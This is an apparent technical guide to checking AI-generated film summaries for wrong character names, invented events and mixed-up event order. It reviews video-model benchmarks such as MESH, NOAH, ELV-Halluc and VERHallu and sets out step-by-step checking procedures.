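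A model can still recognise a film from its images after the names are changed. Gemini 3 Flash identified the films in Bamman's collection from sets of five frames 28.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *DIS-CO* (2025), the small open model Qwen2-VL 7B began to recognise a previously unseen film after training on about 1,500 of the film's frames. The soundtrack also still contains the original names, so the tester has to remove or edit the sound, which takes away information the model would normally have.

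The simplest safeguard, which works with any film, is to ask the same model for a summary using only the title and year, then check that summary against the scene record. If "Anna burns the letter" appears both in this summary and in the one based on the video, the video-based summary is only weak evidence that the model drew the event from the footage. If the event appears only in the video-based summary, the evidence is stronger but not conclusive, because the frames may have triggered memorized plot details that the title and year did not.

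Someone who uses published questions instead of a summary should also ask the model those questions without giving it the title or the video. According to *LongVT* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL scored 40.1% on VideoMME, a general video benchmark, without any frames or subtitles, while guessing would score about 25%. The model may have learned the benchmark's questions in training, and choosing an obscure film would not rule this out if its questions are already online.

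## Checking who did what

A checker with a scene record can look up who burned the letter and compare that name with the one in the summary. A list of wrong names is more useful if the checker can also work out what caused each error. A model has to complete several steps to match the right name to an action, and a failure at each step tends to produce a different kind of mistake.

### From a face to a name

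| Step | What it takes in the film about the letter | Example of an error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the person | Find the woman at the stove, even if she is half turned away | "Mr Hale burns the letter", because his was the last clear face in the scene |
| Recognise her again | Match her to a woman at the breakfast table, who wore different clothes | "A visitor burns the letter" |
| Attach a name | Work out which person at breakfast is Anna | Ruth gets the credit for everything Anna does |
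| Attribute speech | Match each voice to a person | "Tom says the rent is two months late" |
| Keep the link | Carry the right name through when merging scenes | "Ruth sings upstairs, then burns a letter" |

A single video language model does all this internally. *As the Story Unfolds* (Gui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles most of the steps separately. It looks for faces at the start, middle and end of each shot and follows each face through the shot. It then groups similar faces from different shots, assuming that two faces in the same frame belong to different people.

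To identify who is speaking, the system sorts the soundtrack by voice and pairs each voice with the face whose lips move in time with it. This doesn't work when the speaker is off screen or facing away, but once the system has matched a voice to a face in one shot, it can use that match in others.

A character's name usually comes from the dialogue. In 70% of the 1,582 test questions that Gui and colleagues checked by hand, someone addresses the character by name. Another 16% depend on someone talking about the character, 12% on the character introducing themselves, and 2% on written text such as a name badge.

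Direct address is easy to misread because it names the listener, and the camera is often on the speaker. If Ruth is on screen when she says "Anna, sit down", and the film then cuts to Anna, a model that gives the name to the visible face will call Ruth "Anna". Characters also name people they are talking about. "Where's Tom?" probably means that Tom isn't in the room, so none of the visible faces should get his name. Gemini 3.1 Pro misassigned a name in a clip from *Four Weddings and a Funeral* in which a character offers to take Scarlett home. It gave the name Scarlett to the speaker instead of the person standing next to them.

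Films also show people before naming them. The heroine of *Juno* is in the first shot, but a viewer can't connect her face to her name until 7.2 minutes in. A model has to track her as an unnamed person and add the name later. *CAM* (2026) instructs the model to give each unnamed character a placeholder such as "female_1" or "police_1". Before creating a new placeholder, the model must compare the person with everyone already on its list. When the character is named, it must record that the name and the placeholder refer to the same person. A matching error either splits one character into two in the summary or merges two characters into one.

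A character's name can vary even when it is attached to the right person. Other characters call Juno "Mama Bear", and in *Meet the Parents* the speech recognition turned "Focker" into "Fonker" and "Falker". Gui and colleagues' system counts how often it has given each name to a face and uses the most frequent one, so an occasional mistake does little harm, but the system can't correct a mistake that keeps recurring.

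Merging scene descriptions can introduce mistakes about who did what, even after each description has been checked. For example, a correct but clumsy description of the kitchen scene might read, "Anna argues with Mr Hale while Ruth sings upstairs. She burns a letter." Anna burns the letter, but a model that condenses this description without the video may take "she" to be Ruth.

One comparison suggests that systems are much worse at naming characters than at following their faces. Gui and colleagues scored how closely a system's knowledge of each character matched a viewer's over the course of 20 films, with 100 as a perfect match. Their system scored 84.9 for recognising characters from their first appearance, but 54.4 when it also had to have the right name from the moment a viewer could know it. An older method, which used the same face tracking but took names from the subtitles with grammar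 rules, scored 82.9 and 33.4 on the same two measures.

### Telling people apart without names

A test can leave out names to check whether a model can at least tell people apart. *MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used clips from television series and replaced each character's name with a description, such as "a woman wearing green t-shirt". Models answered yes-or-no and four-option questions about who appears in the clip, who is speaking and who does what.

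For the questions about who appears, the easiest descriptions gave only gender, garment and colour. The most detailed added glasses, sleeves, collar, pockets and shade, and each wrong option shared its garment and colour with someone in the clip. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of frames from 8 to 64. The table shows the percentage of four-option questions answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

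| Question and wrong options | InternVL2.5-78B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears? Simple descriptions, 8 frames | 95 | 95 | 84 | 85 |
| Who appears? Detailed descriptions, 8 frames | 78 | 75 | 69 | 60 |
| Who appears? Detailed descriptions, 64 frames | 70 | 70 | 56 | 51 |
| Who does what? People not in the clip | 91 | 81 | 63 | 63 |
| Who does what? People and actions from the clip, wrongly paired | 75 | 64 | 46 | 44 |
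| Who is speaking? People not in the clip | 95 | 88 | 83 | 82 |
| Who is speaking? People in the clip who never speak | 73 | 67 | 73 | 65 |

All four models were better at ruling out someone absent from the scene than at choosing between the people present. If the same holds for summaries, a wrong name will often belong to someone who was in the scene, and a checker who only confirms that Ruth was there will miss many of these errors.

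A test needs both true and false statements because a model can do well on one kind and poorly on the other. On the yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted 88% of the true statements about who did what, but rejected only 40% of the false ones, which paired a person with someone else's action. Qwen2-VL-72B rejected 90% of the false statements but accepted only 55% of the true ones.

More frames did not always help. Yang and colleagues gave six open models detailed descriptions of people along with one frame, four neighbouring frames, or four frames spread across the clip. All six did worse with the spread-out frames than with a single frame. LLaVA-Video-7B's score, for example, fell from 77.8% to 70.7%. A model summarising a film nearly always works from spread-out frames.

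*MESH* identifies people by their clothes within a single clip, so it doesn't test whether a model recognises Anna after she changes clothes. Its wrong pairings include errors like "Mr Hale sings upstairs", but not ones that reverse two people within one action, like "Ruth takes a letter from Anna's coat". The models it tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date even if the pattern has lasted.

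### Swapping the name in the question

A model can score well on questions about a character without following that character. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by changing only the name in the question.

The questions about the order of a character's outfits come from InfiniBench, a benchmark for long videos, and each has five options. The main set had 129 questions about 20 episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*. The three open models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, were tested under nine conditions, with some gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on part of the protocol and received the whole video instead of 16 frames.

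| Condition (*The Big Bang Theory*, %) | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 23.3 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 61.2 |
| Black frames instead of video | 16.3 | 18.6 | 25.6 | – |
| One frame from each relevant stretch | 23.3 | 34.1 | 34.1 | – |
| 32 frames instead of 16 | 21.7 | 41.1 | 46.5 | – |
| Subtitles added | 20.9 | 35.7 | 36.4 | – |
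| Show's title but no video | – | 17.8 | – | – |
| Open-ended answers (average score) | 2.9 | 13.0 | 19.2 | 49.0 |
| Chose an added "cannot determine" option | 0 | 3.1 | 11.6 | – |
| Changed its answer when the name changed | 13.7 | 26.6 | 30.6 | – |

For the condition in the last row, Al-Ratrout and colleagues replaced the character's name with that of another main character, chosen at random, and kept the video and the options the same. Since Sheldon and Leonard wear different clothes, a model that was following Sheldon should usually give a different answer when the question is about Leonard. On 124 pairs of questions per show, the open models changed 14–31% of their answers on *The Big Bang Theory*, 5–17% on *Friends* and 4–14% on *Castle*.

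In the *Big Bang Theory* results, the models changed 7–17% of their answers when the new name belonged to a character of the same gender, and 20–43% when it belonged to a character of a different gender. The researchers conclude that the models used rough visual cues to gender but could not tell individuals of the same gender apart. Some of the effect may also have come from the wording, since a model could reject a list of dresses for Howard without using the video. Repeating the name swap with black frames would have tested this.

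The other conditions test simpler explanations. InternVL2 was about 19 points more accurate with the video than with black frames, so it was getting some information from the picture. Given only the show's title, it scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, so its accuracy probably didn't come from memory of the show. Going from 16 to 32 frames raised Qwen's accuracy by about nine points, but the share of answers it changed after a name swap fell from 30.6% to 28.2%.

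The subtitle check is weaker because the researchers cut the dialogue off at 4,000 characters. That is roughly 700 words, much less than is spoken in a 19-minute sitcom episode. Adding this text did not improve any model's score, but the check doesn't show whether a full transcript with speaker names would help.

### How much the name swaps prove

The main difficulty is that the options may not include the correct answer for the new character. If the question switches from Sheldon to Leonard but all the outfits listed are Sheldon's, a model that can identify Leonard's outfit still has no correct outfit to choose. It might pick "I don't know", one of the five options, or keep its first answer. Nobody knows how often an ideal model would change its answer. The study has no group of people answering the same swapped questions, which would have provided a comparison.

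A model's preference for certain answer options also affects the swap rate. LLaVA chose option A about 70% of the time, so it would often have chosen A for both names regardless of the input. InternVL2 chose E for 42% of the questions, though E was correct for only 24%. A model that defaults to one option isn't following the character either, but a low swap rate can't show whether a model is doing that or confusing Sheldon with Leonard.

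Testing Gemini could have shown how a stronger model behaves, but the researchers' budget ran out after 23 valid pairs, and they did not publish a swap rate for them. A rate based on so few pairs would have been imprecise. If Gemini had changed about half its answers, the 95% confidence interval would have run from roughly 31% to 69%.

The open-ended version avoids the missing-option problem by asking the model to describe each outfit in order. Claude scored the answers as wrong, partly right or fully right, with half a point for partly right. None of the 151 answers from the three open models was fully right, compared with 14 of Gemini's 52. LLaVA described outfits that the character never wore in 81% of its answers, InternVL2 in 72%, Qwen in 31% and Gemini in 13%. Qwen refused to answer in another 31% of cases, and 44% of Gemini's answers were partly right.

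Gemini's drop from 61.2% on multiple-choice questions to 49.0% on open-ended ones may mostly reflect the loss of lucky guesses. A model that could answer 51.5% of the questions and picked at random from five options on the rest would also score 61.2%. The same calculation gives 21.5% for Qwen and 4.1% for LLaVA, both close to their open-ended scores. For InternVL2 it gives 22.5%, well above its open-ended score of 13.0%. The comparison is rough because the open-ended scores come from 47 to 52 questions and the multiple-choice scores from all 129.

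Together, the results are good evidence that these three small models did not reliably follow the named character. They are much weaker evidence about Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose errors were mostly incomplete descriptions, and they include no figures for the models of late 2026. A score on character questions still needs a check like this one before anyone uses it to measure how well a model keeps track of people.

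### Results on larger models

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues published results for two larger models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both predate Gemini 4. They drew a coloured box around each face in a short clip, marked each subtitle with the speaker's colour, and asked the models which colour belonged to a given name. Software had already found the faces, grouped them and matched them to voices, so the models only had to match the name to a colour or answer that the character wasn't visible.

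| Model | 30 older films | Visible characters only | Four films from 2026 | Visible characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.6% | 86.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.6% | 67.7% | 50.9% | 54.5% |
| Random choice | 29.9% | 33.7% | 18.4% | 20.9% |

The four newer films came out after Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended, so the model can't have learned their characters' faces from the films. Its score on visible characters fell by 11 points, but a rise elsewhere left its overall score almost unchanged. Some of the fall is probably due to harder clips, which had more action and bigger crowds, and some may be because the model could no longer rely on memory.

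Gemini did better on the new films when the character wasn't visible. The published percentages imply that it correctly answered "none" on about 50 of 183 such questions about the older films and about 23 of 25 about the new ones. Memory might explain this difference too, because a model that remembers a film can give a name that the clip alone doesn't support, which the test would count as an error. In a clip from *Jerry Maguire*, for example, the expected answer was "none" because the clip didn't contain enough evidence, but Gemini identified the man speaking as Rod Tidwell. This explanation is a guess, since there were only 25 such questions about the new films.

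Naming people across a whole film was much harder than naming them in short clips with the faces already marked. For 20 films, Gui and colleagues asked the Gemini models to list the characters and give the times when each first appeared, was first named and could be seen clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct name and a matching face for 44% of the five most important characters in each film, Gemini 3 Flash for 35%, and the researchers' own system for 63%. Gemini could lose credit for a character it had identified if it gave a wrong timestamp, so 3.1 Pro could probably name more than 44% of these characters in a summary.

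Correct names don't guarantee a correct account of who did what. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) asks 6,327 questions about what characters in 94 recent films know and believe, such as how Logan's trust in Wade changes during *Deadpool & Wolverine*. In one condition, the researchers marked the characters' names in the video, had the open model Qwen3.6 describe each ten-second segment, and gave the same model those descriptions with the subtitles. Its answers contained 22% of the required points and contradicted 17% of the points in the answer key. When the model had the screenplay instead, its answers contained 47% and contradicted 13%. The scores don't separate wrong names from other mistakes, but they suggest that a model can still miss or misstate a lot about the characters when their faces are labelled.

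### Checking the names in a summary

A checker can use the following procedure with the scene record and the film.

1. List every claim that names a person or uses a pronoun for one. Replace the pronouns with names. If "she" could mean either sister, mark the claim as ambiguous instead of choosing the reading that happens to be true.
2. Hide the names. "Ruth takes a letter from Anna's coat" becomes "___ takes a letter from ___'s coat". Ideally, someone who hasn't read the summary fills in the blanks from the scene. This lowers the risk that a wrong name in the summary influences what the checker sees.
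3. Confirm each identity against a moment when the film establishes the name. If someone says "Anna", find out who responds. If the film never shows who performs the action, write "unidentified".
4. For speech, note who speaks, who listens and who they are talking about. "Ruth tells Tom that Anna lied" has three places where a name can go wrong.
5. Compare the names one position at a time, and label any error as wrong person or reversed roles. An action that two people share, as in "Anna and Mr Hale argue", can't have reversed roles.
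6. Record who was mistaken for whom, along with the scene. Include names in descriptions and relationships, such as "Tom, the landlord".

When a claim names two characters, reading it aloud with the names swapped can help catch a reversal. If a summary says "Ruth takes a letter from Anna's coat" but "Anna takes a letter from Ruth's coat" matches the scene, the summary is wrong unless each took a letter from the other's coat.

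Suppose a summary of the film about the letter contains 25 names to check, and three of its claims are wrong:

| Claim in the summary | What happens in the film | Label | Who was mistaken for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth burns the letter." | Anna burns it. | Wrong person | Anna for Ruth |
| "Ruth takes a letter from Anna's coat." | Anna takes it from Ruth's coat. | Reversed roles | Anna for Ruth, and Ruth for Anna |
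| "Tom says the rent is two months late." | Mr Hale says it. | Wrong person | Mr Hale for Tom |

The three false claims contain four wrong names, because the reversal contains two. The checker should keep both counts. The number of false claims goes into the summary's precision, while the number of wrong names shows which characters the model confuses:

| Person in the film | Summary has "Anna" | Summary has "Ruth" | Summary has "Tom" | Summary has "Mr Hale" |
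|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mr Hale | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 25 names, 4 (16%) are wrong. In three of those four errors, the model confuses the sisters, although it gets both of them right most of the time. If it had attached their names to the wrong faces at breakfast, nearly all the names in those two rows would be swapped. Occasional errors like these more likely come from trouble recognising the sisters in particular shots, or from a pronoun mistake made when the model merged scenes. Mr Hale's line might be a speech error, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

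In a scene-by-scene system, the intermediate text shows whether a name was already wrong before merging. When there is no such text, the checker can test the model by swapping names. In separate conversations, the checker can ask "What does Anna do in the kitchen after Mr Hale leaves?" and "What does Ruth do in the kitchen after Mr Hale leaves?" The correct answer to the second question is that Ruth isn't there. If the model describes the burning of the letter both times, it is probably finding the event and accepting whichever name the question contains. The test avoids the missing-option problem because the answers are open-ended and the scene record covers both sisters. A useful test needs about a dozen pairs from different scenes, and most should swap characters of the same gender, since the small models had the most trouble telling those apart.

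## Checking whether each event happened

A summary can name the right characters and still invent an event. For example, "Anna throws Tom out of the house" refers to two characters and a house that are in the film, and it would suit the story, but nothing like it happens. The scene record is less useful for checking events than for checking names, because it has no entry for an event that never happened.

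### Finding the scene and judging the claim

1. Reduce the claim to an event: who did what, to whom, and with what result. Correct any wrong name first, so that a confused character doesn't look like an invented event.
2. Search the scene record for the people, place and objects in the claim, and list every scene that could match.
3. Watch each of those scenes in full, along with the scenes just before and after it. They may show that the event was a dream, a lie or only a plan.
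4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence. If the film supports or contradicts it, note the time. If there is no evidence, list the scenes searched.
5. If the claim also says that one event came before another or caused it, judge that part separately.

| Claim | What the checker finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna burns the letter." | She burns it in the stove at 00:41:20. | Supported |
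| "Mr Hale watches Anna burn the letter." | He leaves at 00:41:05, before she burns it. | Contradicted |
| "Anna throws Tom out of the house." | No scene shows or mentions it. | Without evidence |

A single scene can confirm an event, but ruling one out means searching the whole film. The record shortens this search. Suppose Anna and Tom appear together in 14 of the film's 117 scenes. If those scenes average 57 seconds, rewatching them takes about 13 minutes. The checker should also search the subtitles, since a character might mention a quarrel between Anna and Tom that happened off screen.

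Disproving the claim that Anna throws Tom out takes the whole film, because even if he leaves peacefully in one scene, she could have thrown him out on another evening. A claim about one occasion, such as "Ruth slaps Anna at breakfast", is quicker to check. One scene can disprove a claim that something never happens, such as "Ruth never learns who burned the letter", but confirming it requires checking the whole film.

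Automatic scoring usually skips this search. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) counts any event missing from a reference list as a hallucination, even if the event happened.

*NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives useful criteria for a judge model, a language model that decides whether claims are correct. The judge accepts an event if the reference states it, strongly implies it or describes it in other words. It rejects a new action, a new participant or a contradiction. It also ignores emotions, so "Anna burns the letter out of jealousy" would probably pass even if jealousy was not her motive. Ignoring emotions is reasonable for a video of someone cleaning a car but too lenient for a drama, where motives need a separate check.

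One misreading can produce several false claims. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) describes a 9.4-second clip of small dark balls on a white surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the camera as still and so described the balls as rolling towards the viewer. The mistake appeared in its overview and in its descriptions of all three parts of the clip. A checker should mark every false claim but note which ones share a cause.

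### Filling the gaps between frames

Many invented events probably start as guesses about what happened between two frames. Suppose one sampled frame shows Tom at the front door with his coat on, and the next shows Anna alone, closing the door. Between the two, Tom says goodnight and leaves. A model that missed this might write that Anna threw him out, especially if they had argued earlier. Lee and colleagues use the term narrative prior for a model's tendency to write a coherent story rather than what the frames show.

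Models often guess when the evidence is missing. *VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sampled between 64 and 1,024 frames from each video, had people label which questions those frames could answer, and tested 25 models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL. On the unanswerable questions, the best models declined to answer more than 70% of the time and the worst almost never did. The prompt told the models not to guess. Without that instruction, which a plain request to summarise a film also lacks, most of the models that had declined to answer did so only about half as often.

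Earlier work looked at a simpler version of the problem, in which a model reports a common event in place of a rare one. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) used mostly short clips, such as one of a woman falling off a paddleboard. In results now mainly of historical interest, GPT-4o answered 91.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 48.0% of its free descriptions were right.

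### NOAH's inserted clips

NOAH, published in November 2025, tests what models do with an event that doesn't belong in the story. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 videos from ActivityNet-Captions, a dataset that describes each event in a video separately, and inserted a clip from a different video into each one. The clips were between an eighth and half as long as the original video. Lee and colleagues made nine versions of each video, 9,000 in total, by varying the clip's similarity to the original (high, medium or low) and its position (start, middle or end). The versions average 199 seconds and about six events.

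The models described each video, and GPT-4o compared the descriptions, or captions, with the annotated events. Lee and colleagues calculated five rates:

| Rate | Formula | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption hallucination | Captions with at least one hallucinated event ÷ all captions | 44.2% | 49.4% | 70.5% |
| Event hallucination | Hallucinated events ÷ all events in the caption, averaged over captions | 9.7% | 13.6% | 24.7% |
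| Caption omission | Captions that omit at least one event ÷ all captions | 56.8% | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| Event omission | Omitted original events ÷ all original events, averaged over captions | 15.3% | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| Inserted-event omission | Omitted inserted events ÷ all inserted events, averaged over captions | 19.1% | 40.1% | 34.4% |

The first two rates can differ widely for the same captions. If one caption has two false events out of eight and another has none out of ten, the caption rate is 50% and the event rate is 12.5%, the average of 25% and 0%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44.2% of captions contained a hallucinated event, but on average only 9.7% of a caption's events were hallucinated. In the captions with any hallucination, about 22% of the events were therefore false on average (9.7 / 44.2). A film summary contains many more events than these captions, so the caption rate is a poor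 guide to how many summaries would contain an error.

The ranking of the two commercial models depends on which model judges them. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge, the caption hallucination rate was 47.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.4% for GPT-4o, the reverse of the original order.

These rates don't show how many errors the inserted clips caused, since the models would also have made mistakes on the original videos. Lee and colleagues tested the clips' effect directly with three small open models. Each model described the original video from eight frames, then again from the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The researchers also gave the models eight frames from the inserted clip alone.

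| Model | Hallucinated events, original video | Hallucinated events, with inserted frame | Inserted event omitted, clip alone | Inserted event omitted, combined video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 48.3% | 52.3% | 80.8% | 90.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 46.3% | 47.9% | 68.4% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9% | 26.6% | 56.0% | 58.4% |

The insertion raised the share of hallucinated events by only 1.6 to 4 percentage points, so most of the hallucination occurred without it. The effect also varied by caption. For Video-LLaVA, hallucination increased in 33% of cases and decreased in 28%. Some of the increase could come from misreading the extra frame rather than from fitting events into a coherent story.

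Lee and colleagues take the rise in omissions as evidence that models drop events that don't fit. But the models had eight frames of the clip when it was shown alone and one when it was part of the combined video, so they may have omitted the event because they had less information about it. A fairer test would have used one frame of the clip in both conditions, or eight in both.

Giving a model more frames generally reduced hallucination. For mPLUG-Owl3, the share of hallucinated events fell from 36.7% with 8 frames to 21.5% with 64. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, it fell from 43.1% with 8 frames to 34.4% with 32, then rose to 36.7% with 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted about three-quarters of the inserted events regardless of the number of frames. In a video of average length, 64 frames are about three seconds apart. The same spacing in a 112-minute film would take about 2,160 frames, more than the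 1,500 images OpenAI accepts per request but well within what Gemini models can take at low resolution.

### What NOAH says about drama

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their joins are less natural than real footage, but point out that television series also cut frequently between scenes. The resemblance is limited because the inserted clip in NOAH is never related to the rest of the video, so a model that connects them is always wrong. In a drama, however, a cut from Tom on a train to Ruth at a station probably means that she is waiting for him. Viewers make such connections all the time, and a model that didn't would write a poor summary. A film test would have to include both scenes that are connected and scenes that only seem to be.

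NOAH's videos are also about three minutes long, and the models worked from frames without a soundtrack. Dialogue in a film can correct a wrong guess or encourage one, as Tom's confession does. NOAH also has no controlled comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4o, so its results can't show how much of their hallucination came from a preference for a coherent story.

One of its smaller tests is closer to the task of checking a summary. People wrote 306 false events that would have fitted the videos, and the models had to reject each one while accepting a real event from the same video. Guessing would get 25% of these pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 79.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.8% and GPT-4o 47.1%. A model used to check a summary is therefore likely to accept some invented events because they are plausible.

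### Mixing details from separate events

A checker who looks up each detail separately can miss a mixed event. In the claim "Anna burns the letter during breakfast with Ruth", both the burning and the breakfast are real, but the burning is in scene 41 and the breakfast is in scene 11. The checker can catch the error by writing the scene number next to each part of the claim.

In *ELV-Halluc*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated this kind of error from others. They used 200 videos averaging 11 minutes, each made up of distinct events on one topic, such as the items in a news broadcast. About 11% of the videos they collected came from films or television shows. Each event had a correct caption and two altered versions, one with a detail from another event in the same video and one with a detail that appeared nowhere in the video.

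In one news item about car tariffs, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted a caption that mentioned footage of Donald Trump's inauguration, which belonged to another item. It rejected a caption that mentioned fields of sunflowers, which weren't in the broadcast at all.

A model got credit for a pair only if it accepted the correct caption and rejected the altered one. Lu and colleagues then calculated what share of the errors came from mixing:

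Mixing ratio = (accuracy with outside details − accuracy with details from the same video) ÷ (1 − accuracy with details from the same video)

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 22.0% of pairs right when the false detail came from outside the video and 14.4% when it came from the same video. The model failed 85.6% of the same-video pairs, and the 7.6-point difference implies that about 9% of those failures came from mixing up details within the video. The rest had causes that would also have led the model to accept an outside detail.

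A model can have a low ratio and still be unreliable. GPT-4o had a ratio of 1.0%, but it got only about 9% of all pairs right, so its accuracy had little room to fall on mixed details. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ratio of 9.8% and got 53.1% of pairs right. It also drafted the captions that people then corrected, which may have inflated its accuracy.

The ratio tended to rise with the number of events in a video but not with its length. This suggests that a two-hour film with many short scenes is riskier than one with a few long scenes. For most of the models tested, more frames improved overall accuracy but also raised the ratio, because extra frames give a model more correct details that it can put in the wrong place.

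The supplement to the conference version, *ELV-Halluc* (2026), compares three families of open models. Models that were better at finding when something happened tended to mix events less (a correlation of 0.74), while scores on a general video benchmark were almost unrelated to mixing (0.10). Results have improved somewhat since 2025. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5% for a newer video system, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

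### Mixing unrelated segments

The events in an ELV-Halluc video share a topic, so a model could confuse them because they look alike. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, tested whether models also mix events that have nothing in common. Their May 2026 benchmark has 1,306 videos and 6,618 yes-or-no questions in four parts:

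- 256 long videos with an unrelated advert inserted
- 450 videos that join two clips of people doing different things
- 450 videos that join five such clips
- 150 YouTube videos in which the creator included a sponsored segment

The questions come in groups of three. For a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that is interrupted by a McDonald's advert, the questions are whether Tyson is having McDonald's, whether he is having ramen, which appears nowhere in the video, and whether he is explaining black holes, which he is. Questions like the ramen one measure how often a model answers yes regardless of what the video shows, and questions like the black-hole one measure how often it wrongly answers no.

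The researchers tested 11 open models. The results for the YouTube videos, which are the most natural of the four sets, include some large differences:

| Errors on YouTube videos with sponsored segments | Accepts a mixed event | Accepts an event with an absent detail | Rejects a true event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 open models | 30.2% | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.3% | 22.7% | 1.3% |
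| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.3% | 0.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| People | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averages on the other three sets were similar, with models accepting 24–27% of mixed events and 9–12% of events with an absent detail. Every open model accepted more mixed events than events with an absent detail on every set, except Qwen3-VL 8B on the inserted adverts, where its two rates were almost equal. A general tendency to accept events can't explain this difference. Qwen3-VL's low error rate is less impressive because the model also rejected more than a third of the true events.

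GPT-5.5 accepted 4% to 6% of mixed events on each set, using only 16 frames per video. It is the most recent commercial model in the study, though it is older than the GPT-6 family. This suggests that stronger models make this error much less often, but they still accept mixed events more often than details that were never in the video.

More frames didn't solve this problem either. As the number of frames rose from 8 to 256, Qwen3.5 9B rejected fewer true events but didn't accept fewer mixed ones. For two other models, mixing could get worse with more frames. In the videos made from five clips, models were more likely to mix events that were close together. If the same is true of films, a sequence that cuts back and forth between two storylines is a good place to look for mixed events.

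These are all answers to leading questions, and a model that agrees that Tyson is having McDonald's might never include that in a summary. But false combinations are more believable in a drama. Anna and Ruth live in the same house, and either could burn a letter at breakfast.

*OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer videos with sound, averaging 24 minutes, about the length of a sitcom episode. It uses 1,800 pairs of claims. In each pair, one claim is true and the other attaches the same sights or sounds to the wrong speaker, moment or scene. A model sees one claim at a time and must judge both correctly to get the pair right. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

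Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 67.8% and the open model Qwen3-Omni 41.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a quarter of the pairs, either by accepting a false connection or by rejecting a true one. The score doesn't separate these two errors or measure how often the model would make a false connection unprompted. It is still the strongest sign in this group of studies that a large model from 2026 has trouble keeping events apart in long videos.

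### Inventing an order or a cause

A summary can also describe two real events and get the relationship between them wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VERHallu*, using 574 clips, most of them one to two minutes long, from 14 episodes of *Mr. Bean* and the two films about the character. His behaviour is odd but has a logic to it, so a model can't use what people usually do to work out why he does something.

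Some questions are about why a character did something, what happened next, or which smaller event was part of a larger one. Each has seven options, including false answers written to mislead a model that relies on the setting or the wording. Other questions are about whether one event caused, preceded or contained another, with "none" as a third option. For a final set, the researchers paired each question with a clip in which the event doesn't happen, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined.

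The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro a random sample of 200 questions of each type:

| Correct answers on VERHallu (%) | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it happen? | 94.9 | 65.7 | 46.5 | 14.3 |
| What happened next? | 92.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 14.3 |
| Which event was part of it? | 93.8 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 14.3 |
| Did one event cause the other? | 86.9 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
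| Did one event come before the other? | 85.2 | 35.0 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Did one event contain the other? | 87.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Question about an event not in the clip | 96.8 | 45.0 | 68.5 | 14.3 |

A model that always answered "none" for cause would score 82% on the full set, because 1,238 of its 1,511 pairs have no causal link. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30%. If the sample had the same mix, Gemini 3 Pro labeled at least 63% of the pairs without a causal link as causal, and GPT-4o did so for at least 70%.

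The scores on order are harder to interpret because the labels in the prompt are confusing. "Cause" means that event A causes event B, but "before" means that event B comes before event A. A model could identify the order of events correctly and still choose the wrong label. Gemini 3 Pro was right 55% of the time on the question "What happened next?", which avoids this problem.

When a question asked about an event that wasn't in the clip, Gemini 3 Pro still chose an explanation or another definite answer 55% of the time. So a checker who asks a model "Why does Anna throw Tom out?" may get a reason for something that never happened. "Does Tom leave the house, and if so, how?" is a safer question.

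*Mr. Bean* resembles a drama more than home videos do, but it is mostly silent slapstick, and the researchers chose scenes that defy expectations. The error rates are probably higher than for ordinary scenes. The clips are also too short to test the harder task of connecting a letter that burns in one scene with a confession an hour later. Gemini 3 Pro is older than Gemini 4, so a current model may do better.

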